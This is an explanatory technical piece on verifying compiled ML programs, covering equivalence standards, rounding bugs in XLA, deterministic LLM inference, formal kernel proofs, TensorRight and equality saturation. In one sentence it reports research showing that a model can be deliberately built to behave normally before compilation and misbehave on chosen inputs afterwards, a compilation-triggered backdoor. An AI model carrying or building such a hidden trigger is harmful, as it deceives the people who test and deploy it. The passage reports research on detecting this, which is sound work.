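Two programs are equal over the real numbers if they compute the same function when every operation is exact, with no rounding. A proof of this equality rules out missing terms, wrong indices and errors like the unmasked padding in the 30-column softmax, but it doesn't rule out overflow or loss of precision. A compiler could delete the subtraction that protects softmax from overflow and still meet this standard. In 32-bit floats, exp(89) would then become infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. A verifier that also treats machine integers as unbounded would accept XLA's faulty scatter rewrite, in which an 8-bit index wrapped around.

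Neither standard implies the other. The expressions 10^8 + 1 and 10^8 produce the same bits in 32-bit floats but are different real numbers. Conversely, when `torch.compile` replaced the softmax's row sums with the constant 1.0, the new program agreed with the original over the reals but produced different bits.

A more practical requirement is agreement within an error bound, |C(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε for every x, where ε may depend on x. Conclusions with enough margin then carry over to the compiled program. If an inspector has proved that a score never exceeds 0.90 and ε is 0.01, the compiled score never exceeds 0.91. Obtaining a small ε for a whole model is difficult. If one compilation step changes the result by at most ε₁ and the next by at most ε₂, the total change can reach ε₁ + ε₂, and later layers may amplify an error from an earlier one. Chen and colleagues name formal proofs about such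 deviations as future work.

Testers use an unproved version of this standard whenever they set a tolerance. To reduce false alarms, Cano and colleagues made their reference program approximate exp, log and tanh, and replace extremely small numbers with zero, just as the TPU does. In their experience, even a 5% false-alarm rate made compiler engineers ignore the reports.

The loosest standard requires only that the final decisions match, so that argmax C(x) = argmax M(x), where argmax picks the option with the highest score. The decision is a label for an image classifier, and the next token for a language model that always picks the most likely token. A proof that this holds for every x would let an inspector rely on tests of the source's decisions. The scores could still differ, which matters if other software applies a threshold to them or uses them in training.

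An error bound guarantees that a classifier picks the same label only if the gap between its top two scores is large enough. If each score changes by at most ε, that gap shrinks by at most 2ε, so the label can't change if the gap is larger than 2ε. When the top scores are nearly tied, even a tiny error may change the label. A classifier's scores normally vary continuously with its input, so near-ties occur around every boundary between labels.

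### A rounding error that the program needed

One of the XLA bugs that Cano and colleagues traced shows how much depends on the choice of standard. The program rounds a 32-bit number to 16 bits, converts it back to 32 bits and subtracts the result from the original:

r = x − f32(f16(x)).

The residual r is x minus the nearest 16-bit float. For x = 3.1415927, that float is 3.140625, so r is about 0.00097.

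Programmers use residuals to get precise results from hardware that multiplies only short numbers. PyTorch's tutorial on precision for TPUs illustrates this with an imaginary chip that supports two decimal digits. To multiply 9.111 by 9.222, the program splits each number into a leading part and a residual, giving 9.1 + 0.011 and 9.2 + 0.022. The four products of these parts add up to 84.021642, while multiplying only the leading parts gives 83.72.

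XLA fused the calculation of r into a larger kernel. Both conversions were still in the optimised graph, so reading the graph would not have revealed the fault. But when XLA lowered the kernel, it skipped both conversions, because its default policy is to keep intermediate values in 32-bit registers. Extra precision is usually harmless, but here it made the kernel compute x − x, and all 131,072 residuals became exactly zero. On a reference platform, between 93.7% and 100% of them were non-zero. In the decimal example, the same fault would turn 0.011 and 0.022 into zero and return 83.72 after four multiplications instead of one.

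| Standard | Does it detect the skipped conversions? |
|---|---|
| Bitwise equality | Yes, for any x that a 16-bit float can't hold exactly |
| Equality over the real numbers | No |
| Agreement within an error bound | Only if the bound is small compared with r |
| Agreement of the final decision | Only for inputs where the lost precision changes the decision |

Over the real numbers, converting x to another format leaves it unchanged, so the exact value of r is zero. The faulty kernel also returns zero, so a verifier of this type would not reject it.

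An error bound may not catch this error either. A 16-bit float has 11 significant binary digits, so within its normal range the conversion changes x by at most |x|/2048. Since r is never larger than that, a bound that allows the conversion an error of this size also allows r to be zero. A test with a fixed tolerance of 0.001 would also miss the error for x = 3.1415927. The relative error in r, however, is 100%. Google's debugging tool ranked the suspect parts of the model by their largest relative error, which put this kernel at the top, ahead of matrix products with ordinary rounding differences.

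Comparing decisions would probably have been the least sensitive check, since a model can often lose some precision without changing its answers. Splitting the kernel to inspect its intermediate values didn't work, because those values then went to memory in 16-bit form, which performed the missing rounding. The engineers fixed the bug by forcing 16-bit rounding in that one kernel. This restored every non-zero residual exactly and didn't change the 32-bit sums elsewhere in the model.

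### How often compilation changes a decision

Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of source and compiled models for three compilers, `torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime. They ran three image classifiers in 32-bit floating point on a CPU and a GPU, with 100 random test images for each. The outputs differed in all 18 combinations of compiler, classifier and device, but the predicted labels always agreed. The largest difference in each combination ranged from 10^−12 to 10^−6.

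They call this result observable decision equivalence, meaning agreement on a finite sample, which is much weaker than agreement on all inputs. If compilation changed the label for 3% of such images, a sample of 100 would still show no change about 5% of the time. The sample also provides little evidence about inputs chosen to produce a change.

The team then looked for such inputs in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nobody had tampered with these models. Starting from ordinary photographs, the researchers adjusted the pixels until the top two scores were almost equal, then checked whether `torch.compile` changed the label. They counted a pattern only if a fixed set of pixels changed the label at least 80% of the time when the other pixels were random. They found such patterns for 31 of the 100 models. The patterns are large and artificial, so ordinary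 users are unlikely to encounter them, but they disprove decision equivalence for those models. Chen and colleagues also found that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves normally before compilation and misbehaves on chosen inputs afterwards.

Near-ties matter more in language models, which make a new decision for every token and base each one on the tokens before it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter responses significantly. Reasoning models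 are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

These changes can have little effect on average scores. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave another Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, but the text of the response changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33.

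### Fixing the order of addition

One user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service, because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch and the batch's size partly determines how kernels split their sums. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. When its researchers repeated one matrix product 1,000 times on the same data, they got identical bits each time.

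Their remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For matrix products, they use a single kernel configuration for all shapes, which reduces performance by about 20% compared with cuBLAS. Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, needs a different fix because its sums grow with the text. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 stored entries into four groups of 250 for one batch and choose another split for the next. The batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman question were identical.

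Adding numbers in a fixed order wastes some work. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a batch has enough rows to use the hardware fully, but the fixed-order kernel still splits each sum and then combines the parts. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs reproducible results can force the whole batch onto the slower kernels. The method in *LLM-42* generates tokens with fast kernels, recomputes them in a fixed order and discards any that differ.

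Other recent methods keep the fast kernels and control the conditions they run under. *CoRun* pads each batch to a fixed number of rows while the model generates text, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. Xin and colleagues fix the few values that the serving software uses to choose a kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) instead builds on the kernels from Thinking Machines Lab. The table compares overhead, although the tests used different models and workloads.

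| Source of the measurement | Method | Cost compared with normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | Batch-invariant kernels, better optimised | 34% slower on average |
| *LLM-42* | Batch-invariant kernels, used because one request needs them | 56% lower throughput |
| *BlockLock* | Fixed batch shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |
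| Xin and colleagues | Fixed choice of kernels | 4% to 17% more latency per token |

Xin and colleagues also measured the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs and found that latency was 1.67 to 10.3 times normal. The highest figures come from servers so overloaded that their queues kept growing.

The newer methods make outputs reproducible with fairly little overhead, but only within narrow limits. Xin and colleagues guarantee matching outputs only for the same model, deployment and settings. They also assume that each kernel is batch-invariant, and leave it to the user to supply such kernels. It is often impossible to tell from the source code whether two different kernels agree bit for bit. In one model, two versions of an attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities, while in another, all 18 tuned configurations of a different kernel agreed exactly.

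Determinism makes it possible to compare two runs exactly, which is useful for checking a computation by repeating it. It doesn't show that the compiled program matches its source. A deterministic kernel that leaves padding unmasked returns the same wrong probabilities every time.

Exact agreement can also affect whether training succeeds. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a language model's answers and another recomputes their probabilities to update the model. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, ordinary kernels rounded differently in the two programs, and the model's reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. When the two programs produced identical bits, training remained stable and the reward reached 0.843, but each token took 18% more time.

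### Proofs that include rounding

A proof can cover rounding only if its formal model contains floats. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) use such a model in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, whereas the related kernel verifiers in their comparison don't reason about floating-point behaviour directly. They had language models write CUDA kernels for 30 PyTorch programs, including matrix products, softmax and common activation functions. Software that uses no AI translates each program and its kernel into Lean. An SMT solver or an AI agent then tries to prove that the two give the same 32-bit floats for every input.

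Functions such as exp are a problem because the floating-point standard doesn't require a particular rounding for them. Browne and colleagues therefore represent exp as a function with no known properties. A sigmoid kernel that computes 1/(1 + exp(−x)) passes if the source has the same formula, since both apply the same function to the same number. The solver can't replace exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) with that formula, which is correct because the two are equal over the reals but can differ in floats.

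The proofs caught errors that real arithmetic can't express. Floats have a positive and a negative zero, and one kernel for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, returned −0 for the input −0, where the PyTorch specification requires +0. In a softmax kernel, the CUDA function for finding the largest score ignored NaNs, while the specification's version passes them on. But the prover also rejected a correct ReLU kernel because the automation couldn't connect its code to the specification.

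Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with equivalence proofs for all 30 programs, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 18. These proofs assume that a kernel's threads run one after another, so a separate tool has to rule out conflicts between threads. Both checks succeeded for 22 of Claude's kernels and 11 of GPT's.

An inspector applying such a proof to a real GPU needs a few more assumptions. The source and the kernel must use the same implementation of exp, which is reasonable on one device with one library but can fail if the reference runs on a CPU. For matrix products, the specification fixes the order of addition, so a faster kernel that regroups the sum would need a new specification or a weaker standard. The proof also doesn't extend past the CUDA code. NVCC uses fused multiply-adds, which round once instead of twice, unless engineers turn the feature off, so the machine code's results can still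 differ from the proved kernel's in the last digits.

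## Proving that graph rewrites hold for every tensor shape

Browne and colleagues need a new proof for each program and kernel, but a proof about a graph rewrite applies to every program in which a compiler uses that rewrite.

A rewrite rule has a left side, which is the pattern that the compiler looks for in the graph, and a right side, which replaces it. Many rules also have a precondition that limits when the compiler may make the replacement. For example, suppose pad(Y, l) adds l zeros at the start of a vector Y, or removes entries from the start if l is negative. A compiler can merge two paddings into one:

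pad(pad(Y, l₁), l₂) ⇒ pad(Y, l₁ + l₂), provided l₁ ≥ 0 and l₂ ≥ 0.

Without the precondition, the rule would be wrong. For example, if Y = [7, 8], l₁ = −1 and l₂ = 1, the left side removes the 7 and then adds a zero, which gives [0, 8]. The right side adds no padding and returns [7, 8].

The rule doesn't specify the length of Y or its number of axes, so a compiler may apply it to tensors of any rank and size. Arora and colleagues found that most rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier are general in this way. Every tensor's shape is fixed by the time XLA compiles a program, so a checker could instead compare the two sides of a rule at those shapes only. But it would have to repeat the work for each new shape, and each check could involve tensors with millions of entries. A general proof is also more useful to an inspector who distrusts a program's author, because the author can't break a proved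 rule by choosing an unusual shape.

### Axioms and random tests

Version 1.14 of Google's TensorFlow contained 155 handwritten graph rewrites in about 53,000 lines of C++. *TASO* (Jia, Padon and colleagues, 2019) replaced this kind of code with a program that finds rules automatically. It builds every graph of up to four operations from a fixed list, runs each one on the same random integers, and pairs up the graphs whose outputs match. This gave 28,744 candidate rules, of which 743 remained after TASO removed redundant ones.

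The SMT solver Z3 then proved all 743 rules from 43 axioms about the operations. One rule replaces two matrix products, AB and AC, with a single larger product by placing B and C side by side, computing A[B C] and splitting the result. The proof needs two axioms: A[B C] equals [AB AC], and splitting [P Q] returns P and Q. Together they show that the new graph returns AB and AC. The proof does not use the sizes of the matrices, so the rule holds for every size for which the axioms hold.

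Jia and colleagues wrote the axioms by hand and used Z3 to check each one in real arithmetic for all tensor sizes up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4. This catches many mistakes, such as an axiom that treats a convolution as linear even when a ReLU follows it. But an axiom that holds up to length 4 and fails at length 5 would pass, and any rule derived from it could be false. The axioms also leave out tensor shapes.

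Two years later, *PET*, by Wang, Zhai and colleagues, used random tests with a known error rate. PET allows rewrites that are wrong in part of the output and then recomputes that part. For example, it may join two images side by side and run one convolution on the larger image, which is faster but gives wrong values along the seam. PET therefore has to determine exactly which entries are correct.

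PET compares tensor programs that are linear in each of their inputs, such as matrix products and convolutions. It divides the output into boxes in which every entry is a sum over the same range. A 3 × 3 convolution with zero padding has nine boxes: the interior, the four edges and the four corners. Wang and colleagues prove that if the output has m axes, two programs that agree at m + 1 suitably chosen positions in a box agree everywhere in it. Convolution outputs normally have four axes, so five positions per box are enough, however large the image.

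PET tests each position by running both programs on random integers modulo the prime p = 2³¹ − 1. If the programs have n inputs and differ at that position, the probability that t random tests all miss the difference is at most (n/p)^t. A convolution has two inputs, the image and the kernel, so the probability that a single test misses a difference is less than one in a billion.

This error rate is low enough for almost any purpose, but the result covers only one program at one set of shapes. PET also can't handle preconditions, and it has to split each program at nonlinear operations such as ReLU.

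### A rule that is true only for vectors

Even a complete proof for one rank may not extend to the next. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with the rule SliceDyUpSlice. Along each axis of a tensor, its left side keeps the first half and its right side keeps every second entry. Both sides then set an entry to zero if all its indices are 1 or more.

For the vector [1, 2, 3, 4], the left side keeps [1, 2] and the right side keeps [1, 3]. Both then replace the second entry with zero and return [1, 0]. The two sides agree for vectors of any length, because only the entry at index 0 is not replaced, and it is the same on both sides.

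Now take the 4 × 4 matrix that holds the numbers from 1 to 16 in order, row by row, so that its first row runs from 1 to 4 and its third from 9 to 12.

| | After the slice | After writing the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Left side | [[1, 2], [5, 6]] | [[1, **2**], [5, 0]] |
| Right side | [[1, 3], [9, 11]] | [[1, **3**], [9, 0]] |

The results differ at [1, 0] and at [0, 1], where the left side has 2 and the right side has 3. These entries remain because one of their indices is 0. A verifier that checked vectors of every length but no matrices would accept this false rule.

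A verifier can't check every rank in turn because there are infinitely many. Arora and colleagues prove that each rule in their language has a rank beyond which no further checks are necessary. Their verifier, TensorRight, calculates such a rank and checks all the cases up to it.

### How TensorRight covers every rank

A user starts by restating the rule in TensorRight's own language, whose operators closely follow those in XLA's graphs. The language groups axes that the rule treats alike into an "aggregated axis", which can stand for any number of ordinary axes. SliceDyUpSlice treats all axes alike, so it needs only one group. A rule about matrix products needs separate groups for the axes that the product sums over and the axes that remain in the result. Some groups must also have equal numbers of axes. In the rule (A + Aᵀ)ᵀ ⇒ A + Aᵀ, for example, the transpose swaps two groups, so the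 sum makes sense only if they match. TensorRight puts such groups in the same "rank class".

Next, TensorRight needs a mathematical meaning for each operator. Its denotational semantics treats a tensor as a function from positions to values, and defines an operator by the value it returns at an arbitrary position a. For padding at the start of each axis, and for a slice with start s and step p, the definitions are

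pad(t, l)[a] = t[a − l] if a ≥ l on every axis, and 0 otherwise;

slice(t, s, p)[a] = t[s + p·a].

Each of a, l, s and p has one number per axis, and the arithmetic applies to each axis separately. With these definitions, TensorRight can reduce a rule about whole tensors to a claim about one position. For SliceDyUpSlice, both sides are 0 if a ≥ 1 on every axis. Otherwise, the left side is Y[a] and the right side is Y[2a].

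Suppose a rule fails for some tensor with k + 1 axes, so that its two sides differ at some position. Arora and colleagues show that if k is large enough, one can delete an axis and the rule will still fail. The deletion must leave two things unchanged.

- **The truth of each condition.** A condition such as "a ≥ 1 on every axis" stays true whichever axis one deletes. If it is false on two or more axes, it also stays false. Only if it is false on exactly one axis must that axis stay.
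- **The difference between entries.** If the rule reads two different entries of Y, they must remain different after the deletion, because one entry can't hold two values. Their positions differ on at least one axis, and keeping one such axis is enough.

Each condition and each pair of reads therefore protects at most one axis. The precondition can't cause trouble, because it applies to every axis separately and remains true when one of them disappears. If the rule has m conditions and reads n different positions of its input tensor, a sufficient rank is

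k = max(1, n(n − 1)/2 + m).

For a rule with several input tensors, TensorRight adds up the first term over all of them. Repeated deletions turn any failure at a rank above k into a failure at rank k, so a rule that holds for ranks 1 to k holds for every rank.

SliceDyUpSlice reads two positions, Y[a] and Y[2a], and has one condition, so k = 1 + 1 = 2. At rank 3, one of its failures is at position [0, 0, 1]. The condition is false on the first two axes, so either can be deleted. The third must stay because it is the only axis on which the two reads, at [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 2], differ. Deleting one of the first two axes gives [0, 1], the entry that differed in the matrix above. Neither remaining axis can be deleted, because one keeps the condition false and the other keeps the two reads distinct.

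The formula sometimes gives a higher limit than necessary. The padding rule reads one position and has two conditions, a ≥ l₂ and a ≥ l₁ + l₂, so the formula gives a limit of 2. Checking rank 1 would be enough, because the second condition implies the first under the rule's precondition. If a rule has several rank classes, TensorRight calculates a limit for each and checks every combination of ranks within those limits.

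Each remaining case has a fixed number of axes, but their lengths are still unknown. TensorRight passes the lengths and positions to Z3 as unbounded integers. It represents Y as an arbitrary function from positions to values, so it never has to build a tensor of any particular size. Assuming that the precondition holds and the left side is valid, Z3 looks for a counterexample to any of three claims:

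- both sides have the same shape;
- every valid position on the left is also valid on the right;
- the values at an arbitrary valid position are equal.

Z3 can't write out a sum of unknown length, so TensorRight instead tries to show that both sides of a rewrite add up the same collection of terms. Suppose the left side joins two lists, A and B, and sums the result, while the right side sums each list and adds the totals. If A has length p, term k of the joined list matches term k of A when k < p, and term k − p of B otherwise. The user supplies this matching as a hint, and Z3 checks that it pairs every term exactly once and that paired terms are equal.

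Arora and colleagues count 17 rules with sums as verified, but only 13 follow from such a hint. For the other four, either Z3 couldn't confirm the matching or no one-to-one matching exists, so the user has to complete the argument.

### A case that XLA's developers declined to consider

Some of XLA's preconditions are stricter than the mathematics requires. The rule FoldConvInputPad applies when a program pads a tensor with zeros and then runs a convolution on it. A convolution in XLA can add its own padding, so the compiler can remove the separate padding step and increase the convolution's padding instead.

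Both operations can also insert zeros between entries, which complicates the rule. The padding operator does this through interior padding. A convolution does it through base dilation, where a dilation of d inserts d − 1 zeros between neighbouring entries. XLA applies the rule only if the interior padding is 0 and the dilation is 1. In a source code comment, the developers write that combining interior padding is not trivial and "we cowardly refuse to think about it".

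Arora and colleagues did work it out. Let the padding operator add p_low zeros at the start, p_high at the end and p_int between neighbours. Let the convolution have padding c_low and c_high and dilation d. A single convolution then gives the same result with these settings:

new low padding = c_low + d · p_low

new high padding = c_high + d · p_high

new dilation = d + d · p_int

For example, if the input is [7, 8] and p_low = 1, p_high = 0 and p_int = 1, the padding operator returns [0, 7, 0, 8]. A convolution with d = 2 and c_low = 1 then spreads these entries out and adds a zero at the start, which gives [0, 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, 8]. The formulas give the single convolution a dilation of 4 and a low padding of 3, which produce the same eight numbers from [7, 8]. Adding the two low paddings, as XLA's restricted rule does, would give 2 and shift everything by one place.

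TensorRight proved the general rule without the precondition. But the developers had good reason to be careful. In 2026, Cano and colleagues listed invalid folding of dilated padding among the defects they had fixed in XLA's graph simplifiers.

### Which rules TensorRight can prove

Arora and colleagues tried all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier. They could express 121 of them in TensorRight's language and proved 115, or 66% of the total. They also assessed how many rules TASO and PET could handle. In the table, the numbers in brackets show how many rules each system proved.

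| Type of rule | In XLA | TensorRight | TASO | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic on each entry | 56 | 46 (45) | 11 (5) | 11 (11) |
| Functions such as exp, log and power | 10 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Sums, matrix products and convolutions | 22 | 20 (17) | 0 (0) | 2 (0) |
| Rules that depend on memory layout | 29 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (2) |
| Other rules, such as those for slices and padding | 58 | 54 (52) | 3 (1) | 3 (3) |
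| **Total** | **175** | **121 (115)** | **14 (6)** | **18 (16)** |

The totals understate the difference, because TensorRight's proofs cover every rank and size, while the other two systems establish a weaker result. Much of the gap comes from preconditions. XLA has 61 rules with preconditions. TensorRight proved 34 of them, and TASO and PET can't express any. TASO would also have needed new axioms for eight of its 14 rules.

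TensorRight took less than a second for 108 of the 115 proofs and about 23 seconds for the slowest. The formula required only one case for 110 of the proofs. Developers could run a check this fast every time they edit a rule and use any counterexample to see what to fix.

TensorRight can't express 54 of the 60 rules without a proof. The largest group is the 29 rules that depend on memory layout, mainly through the operators reshape and bitcast. A reshape reads a tensor's entries in order and arranges them in a new shape. For example, it can turn the 2 × 3 matrix [[1, 2, 3], [4, 5, 6]] into the 3 × 2 matrix [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6]]. Counting from zero, entry [i, j] of the new matrix is number 2i + j in the sequence, so it comes from row ⌊(2i + j)/3⌋ and column (2i + j) mod 3 of the old one. Each old index depends on both new indices and on the axis lengths. TensorRight's argument relies on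 treating axes separately, but deleting an axis here would rearrange all the entries. A bitcast reinterprets stored data and may not preserve the boundaries between entries.

Arora and colleagues note that some of XLA's reshape rules use only simple cases, which a later version of their tool might support. Proof assistants can already handle reshapes, but a person has to write the proofs, as Liu and colleagues at MIT did for scheduling rewrites in Rocq.

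Most of the other rules that TensorRight can't express involve functions that the solvers handle badly, such as logarithms, or operators that its developers haven't added, such as scatter and gather. TensorRight also failed to prove six rules that its language can express. Proof attempts for three timed out, mainly because the rules contain division or remainders, and the other three need facts about sums that TensorRight lacks.

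### From a proved rule to the running compiler

XLA performs a rewrite by running C++ code that searches the graph for a pattern, tests the precondition and builds the replacement. A person reads this code and restates the rule in TensorRight's language. TensorRight proves the restated rule, but nothing checks that it agrees with the C++ code.

A compiler can implement a rewrite incorrectly even when the underlying rule is provable. XLA's rewrite of running totals was faulty because the C++ code ignored an integer conversion, although the rule itself is true and a verifier could have proved it.

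Work on LLVM suggests one way to narrow this gap. LLVM's InstCombine pass contains thousands of small rewrites in C++, such as replacing x + x with a shift of x by one bit. In *Toward A More Declarative InstCombine*, Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues (2026) try to recover general rules from examples of what the compiler does. They gave an AI agent 1,553 pairs of expressions from LLVM rewrites and asked it to generalise the simplest ones. The agent could test its guesses with a verifier as it worked. It produced 309 rules, and the verifier proved all of them for every integer width up to 64 bits.

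Bhat and colleagues' verifier also solves a problem of scale similar to TensorRight's. One rule replaces two widening steps, which add zeros at the front of a number and then copy its top bit, with a single step that adds only zeros. The replacement is correct only if the first step adds at least one zero. Otherwise, widening the three-bit number 101 to seven bits would give 1111101 instead of 0000101. The rule involves three widths, so there are 262,144 combinations, and LLVM's existing checker would need 18.5 hours to try them all. Bhat and colleagues store every number in 65 bits and mask the unused bits. The widths then become ordinary unknowns in a single query, which takes about a second.

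LLVM can't yet execute the recovered rules in place of its C++ code, and the verifier doesn't support floating-point numbers. A rule that fits the examples may also differ from the C++ code in cases the examples don't cover.

The other option is for the compiler to run the same rules that were proved. *SuperTensor-lean*, an open-source graph optimiser written in Lean, has 48 rules, each with a proof that its two sides are equal for all inputs. Lean rejects any rule that lacks one. One rule combines successive reshapes, which TensorRight can't express. But the project has no rewrite rules for convolutions, and it lists tests on real models as future work. Its proofs also assume that addition is associative, so they don't apply to floats.

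TensorRight idealises arithmetic too. It doesn't account for floating-point precision, and because it treats integers as unbounded, its proofs can't rule out wraparound errors like the one in XLA's scatter rewrite. Cano and colleagues also fixed an index overflow in XLA's handling of nested slices.

Even a correct rule, correctly implemented, can produce an invalid graph if the compiler applies it in the wrong place. Jia and colleagues give the example of A × relu(A × B). Both products have A as their left input, so the rule that merges AB and AC appears to apply, with relu(AB) as C. But the second product needs the result of the first, so merging them creates an operation that depends on its own output. TASO therefore checks for cycles after every rewrite. How an optimiser searches for and combines rules is a separate problem from whether each rule is correct.

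Two other projects address related problems. *Prism* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with TASO, uses symbols for some execution parameters, so that one graph represents a whole family of programs. *AccelSync* (2026) checks synchronisation in accelerator programs after lowering, and presents its checks as a complement to TensorRight because synchronisation errors arise below the graph level.

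Four of TensorRight's developers also worked at Google on the search for XLA bugs that Cano and colleagues describe. That search still found unsound rewrites. Cano and colleagues report that AI models now write individual pieces of compiler code well, and that the models' failures mostly involve assumptions that maintainers never wrote down. They recommend turning those assumptions into explicit preconditions and automated checks.

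## Applying rewrites with equality saturation

A compiler with a list of correct rules still has to decide which one to apply first, and an early choice can block a better one later. Yang, Phothilimthana and colleagues (2021), in *Equality Saturation for Tensor Graph Superoptimization*, give the example (a × 2) / 2. A compiler may rewrite this as (a ≪ 1) / 2, because shifting a binary number left by one place doubles it and is usually faster than multiplying. But ordinary rewriting discards the old form, so the compiler can no longer cancel the two 2s and simplify the expression to a.

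The order in which a compiler applies rewrites can affect the final program, which compiler engineers call the phase-ordering problem. TASO tries many sequences of rewrites and backtracks, a search that took almost three minutes for one small network. Equality saturation keeps every form of the program that the rules produce and chooses among them at the end.

### How an e-graph grows

Storing every form separately would take exponential space. Equality saturation instead uses an e-graph, a data structure that researchers developed in the late 1970s for theorem provers and that SMT solvers still use. Willsey, Nandi and colleagues (2020), in *egg*, describe an open-source library for building e-graphs, which all the optimisers in the next three subsections use. An e-graph has two kinds of parts:

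- An e-node is an operator together with a list of e-classes as its inputs.
- An e-class is a set of e-nodes that all compute the same value.

An e-node's inputs are classes, so it represents every combination of their forms. If the two inputs of an addition have ten forms each, a single e-node represents 100 forms of the sum.

The optimiser first turns the program into an e-graph with one e-node per class. It then repeats four steps.

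1. **Match.** It finds every place in the e-graph where the left side of a rule occurs.
2. **Add.** For each match, it adds the right side as new e-nodes, reusing any that already exist.
3. **Merge.** It combines the e-class of the right side with the e-class of the left side.
4. **Restore consistency.** If b and c are now in the same class, f(b) and f(c) must be equal too, so it merges their classes. This can force further merges higher up.

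The loop stops at saturation, when a round adds nothing new, or when it reaches a limit on time, size or rounds. Older e-graphs restored consistency after every merge. Willsey and colleagues restore it once per round, which made equality saturation 21 times faster in their tests.

In the example, the shift rule adds a ≪ 1 to the class of a × 2 but doesn't remove a × 2. The rule (x × y) / z → x × (y / z) can therefore still match, and it adds a × (2 / 2). The rules x / x → 1 and x × 1 → x then merge the class of the whole expression with the class of a. That class now contains a product whose first input is the class itself, so it represents infinitely many expressions, including a, a × 1 and a × 1 × 1.

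### Choosing between AB + AC and A(B + C)

*Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a program that computes AB + AC. Suppose all three matrices are 1024 × 1024. The rule XY + XZ → X(Y + Z) matches the whole program. Applying it creates one new class, S, and adds a second e-node to the result's class, R.

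| E-class | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | The three inputs | Unchanged |
| P | A × B | A × B |
| Q | A × C | A × C |
| S | – | B + C |
| R (result) | P + Q | P + Q, **A × S** |

If the program goes on to apply exp to the result, the exp e-node has R as its input and now covers both forms.

The last stage, extraction, picks one e-node from each class the final program needs. Here the cost can be the number of arithmetic operations. A product of two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions, and a sum of two matrices takes n² additions. For n = 1024, that is 2,146,435,072 operations for a product and 1,048,576 for a sum.

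| Form | Products | Sums | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB + AC | 2 | 1 | 4,293,918,720 |
| A(B + C) | 1 | 1 | 2,147,483,648 |

Extraction works upwards from the inputs, finds the cheapest e-node in each class, and picks A × S for R. This halves the work.

The expressions AB + AC and A(B + C) are equal over the real numbers but can differ in floating-point arithmetic. Let A be the row [1, 1], B the column [10^8, −10^8] and C the column [1, 0]. In 32-bit floats, AB is 0 and AC is 1, so AB + AC is 1. But B + C rounds to [10^8, −10^8], so A(B + C) is 0.

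### TENSAT

Yang and colleagues established equality saturation for neural-network graphs with TENSAT. They kept TASO's rules and cost model and replaced only the search, which makes the two systems easy to compare.

Some of TASO's best rules have several outputs. The rule that computes AB and AC as one larger product replaces two results at once, but standard matching finds only one expression at a time. TENSAT searches for each product separately and then pairs up those that share an input. N products with a common input lead to about N² new ones in the first round and N⁴ in the second, so by default TENSAT applies these rules in only one round. It also stops the whole search after 15 rounds or at 50,000 e-nodes. Stopping early may miss the fastest graph, but every form found is still equal to the original.

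Merging products can also create an operation that depends on its own output, as in the earlier example A × relu(A × B). An e-graph can safely contain such a cycle, but a program with one can't run. At the start of each round, TENSAT records which classes each e-node depends on, and it skips any match that would create a cycle. Several matches in the same round can still form a cycle together, so TENSAT searches for cycles afterwards and bans the newest e-node in each.

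Extraction is harder when outputs share work. Suppose AB and AC take 10 microseconds each and the joined product takes 16. A method that considers each output alone prefers 10 to 16 both times and ends up with 20. TENSAT considers all the choices together by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. For each e-node i, let c_i be its measured running time and let x_i be 1 if TENSAT selects it and 0 otherwise. TENSAT minimises

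Σ c_i x_i

subject to two conditions: it must select exactly one e-node in the result's class, and for every selected e-node it must select at least one e-node in each input class. On the image classifier NasNet-A, choosing separately for each class made the model slower, at 22.5 milliseconds instead of 17.8. The integer program brought it down to 16.6.

Filtering out cycles before the solver runs keeps this problem manageable. After two rounds of multi-output rules, the solver took between 75 and 510 seconds on three models with the cycles already removed. When it also had to avoid cycles itself, it found no solution for any of them within an hour.

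Across seven models on an NVIDIA T4 GPU, TENSAT's graphs ran up to 16% faster than TASO's, and TENSAT found them 48 times faster on average. For SqueezeNet, however, extra rounds of multi-output rules made the final graph slower. The cost model adds up the running times of separate operations and predicted savings that didn't appear when the whole graph ran.

### Prism and EquiForge

E-graphs can also test whether two programs are equal. The test adds both programs to the same e-graph, applies the rules and checks whether they end up in the same class. Prism, published by Wu and colleagues in April 2026, generates candidate GPU kernels by exhaustive search and uses this test to check each one against the original program.

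To do this, Prism has to describe how a kernel divides its work. It uses four operators: part splits a tensor among parallel workers, repl gives each worker a copy, comb joins the workers' pieces together, and red adds them up. One of its axioms is

red(part(A, columns) × part(B, rows)) = A × B.

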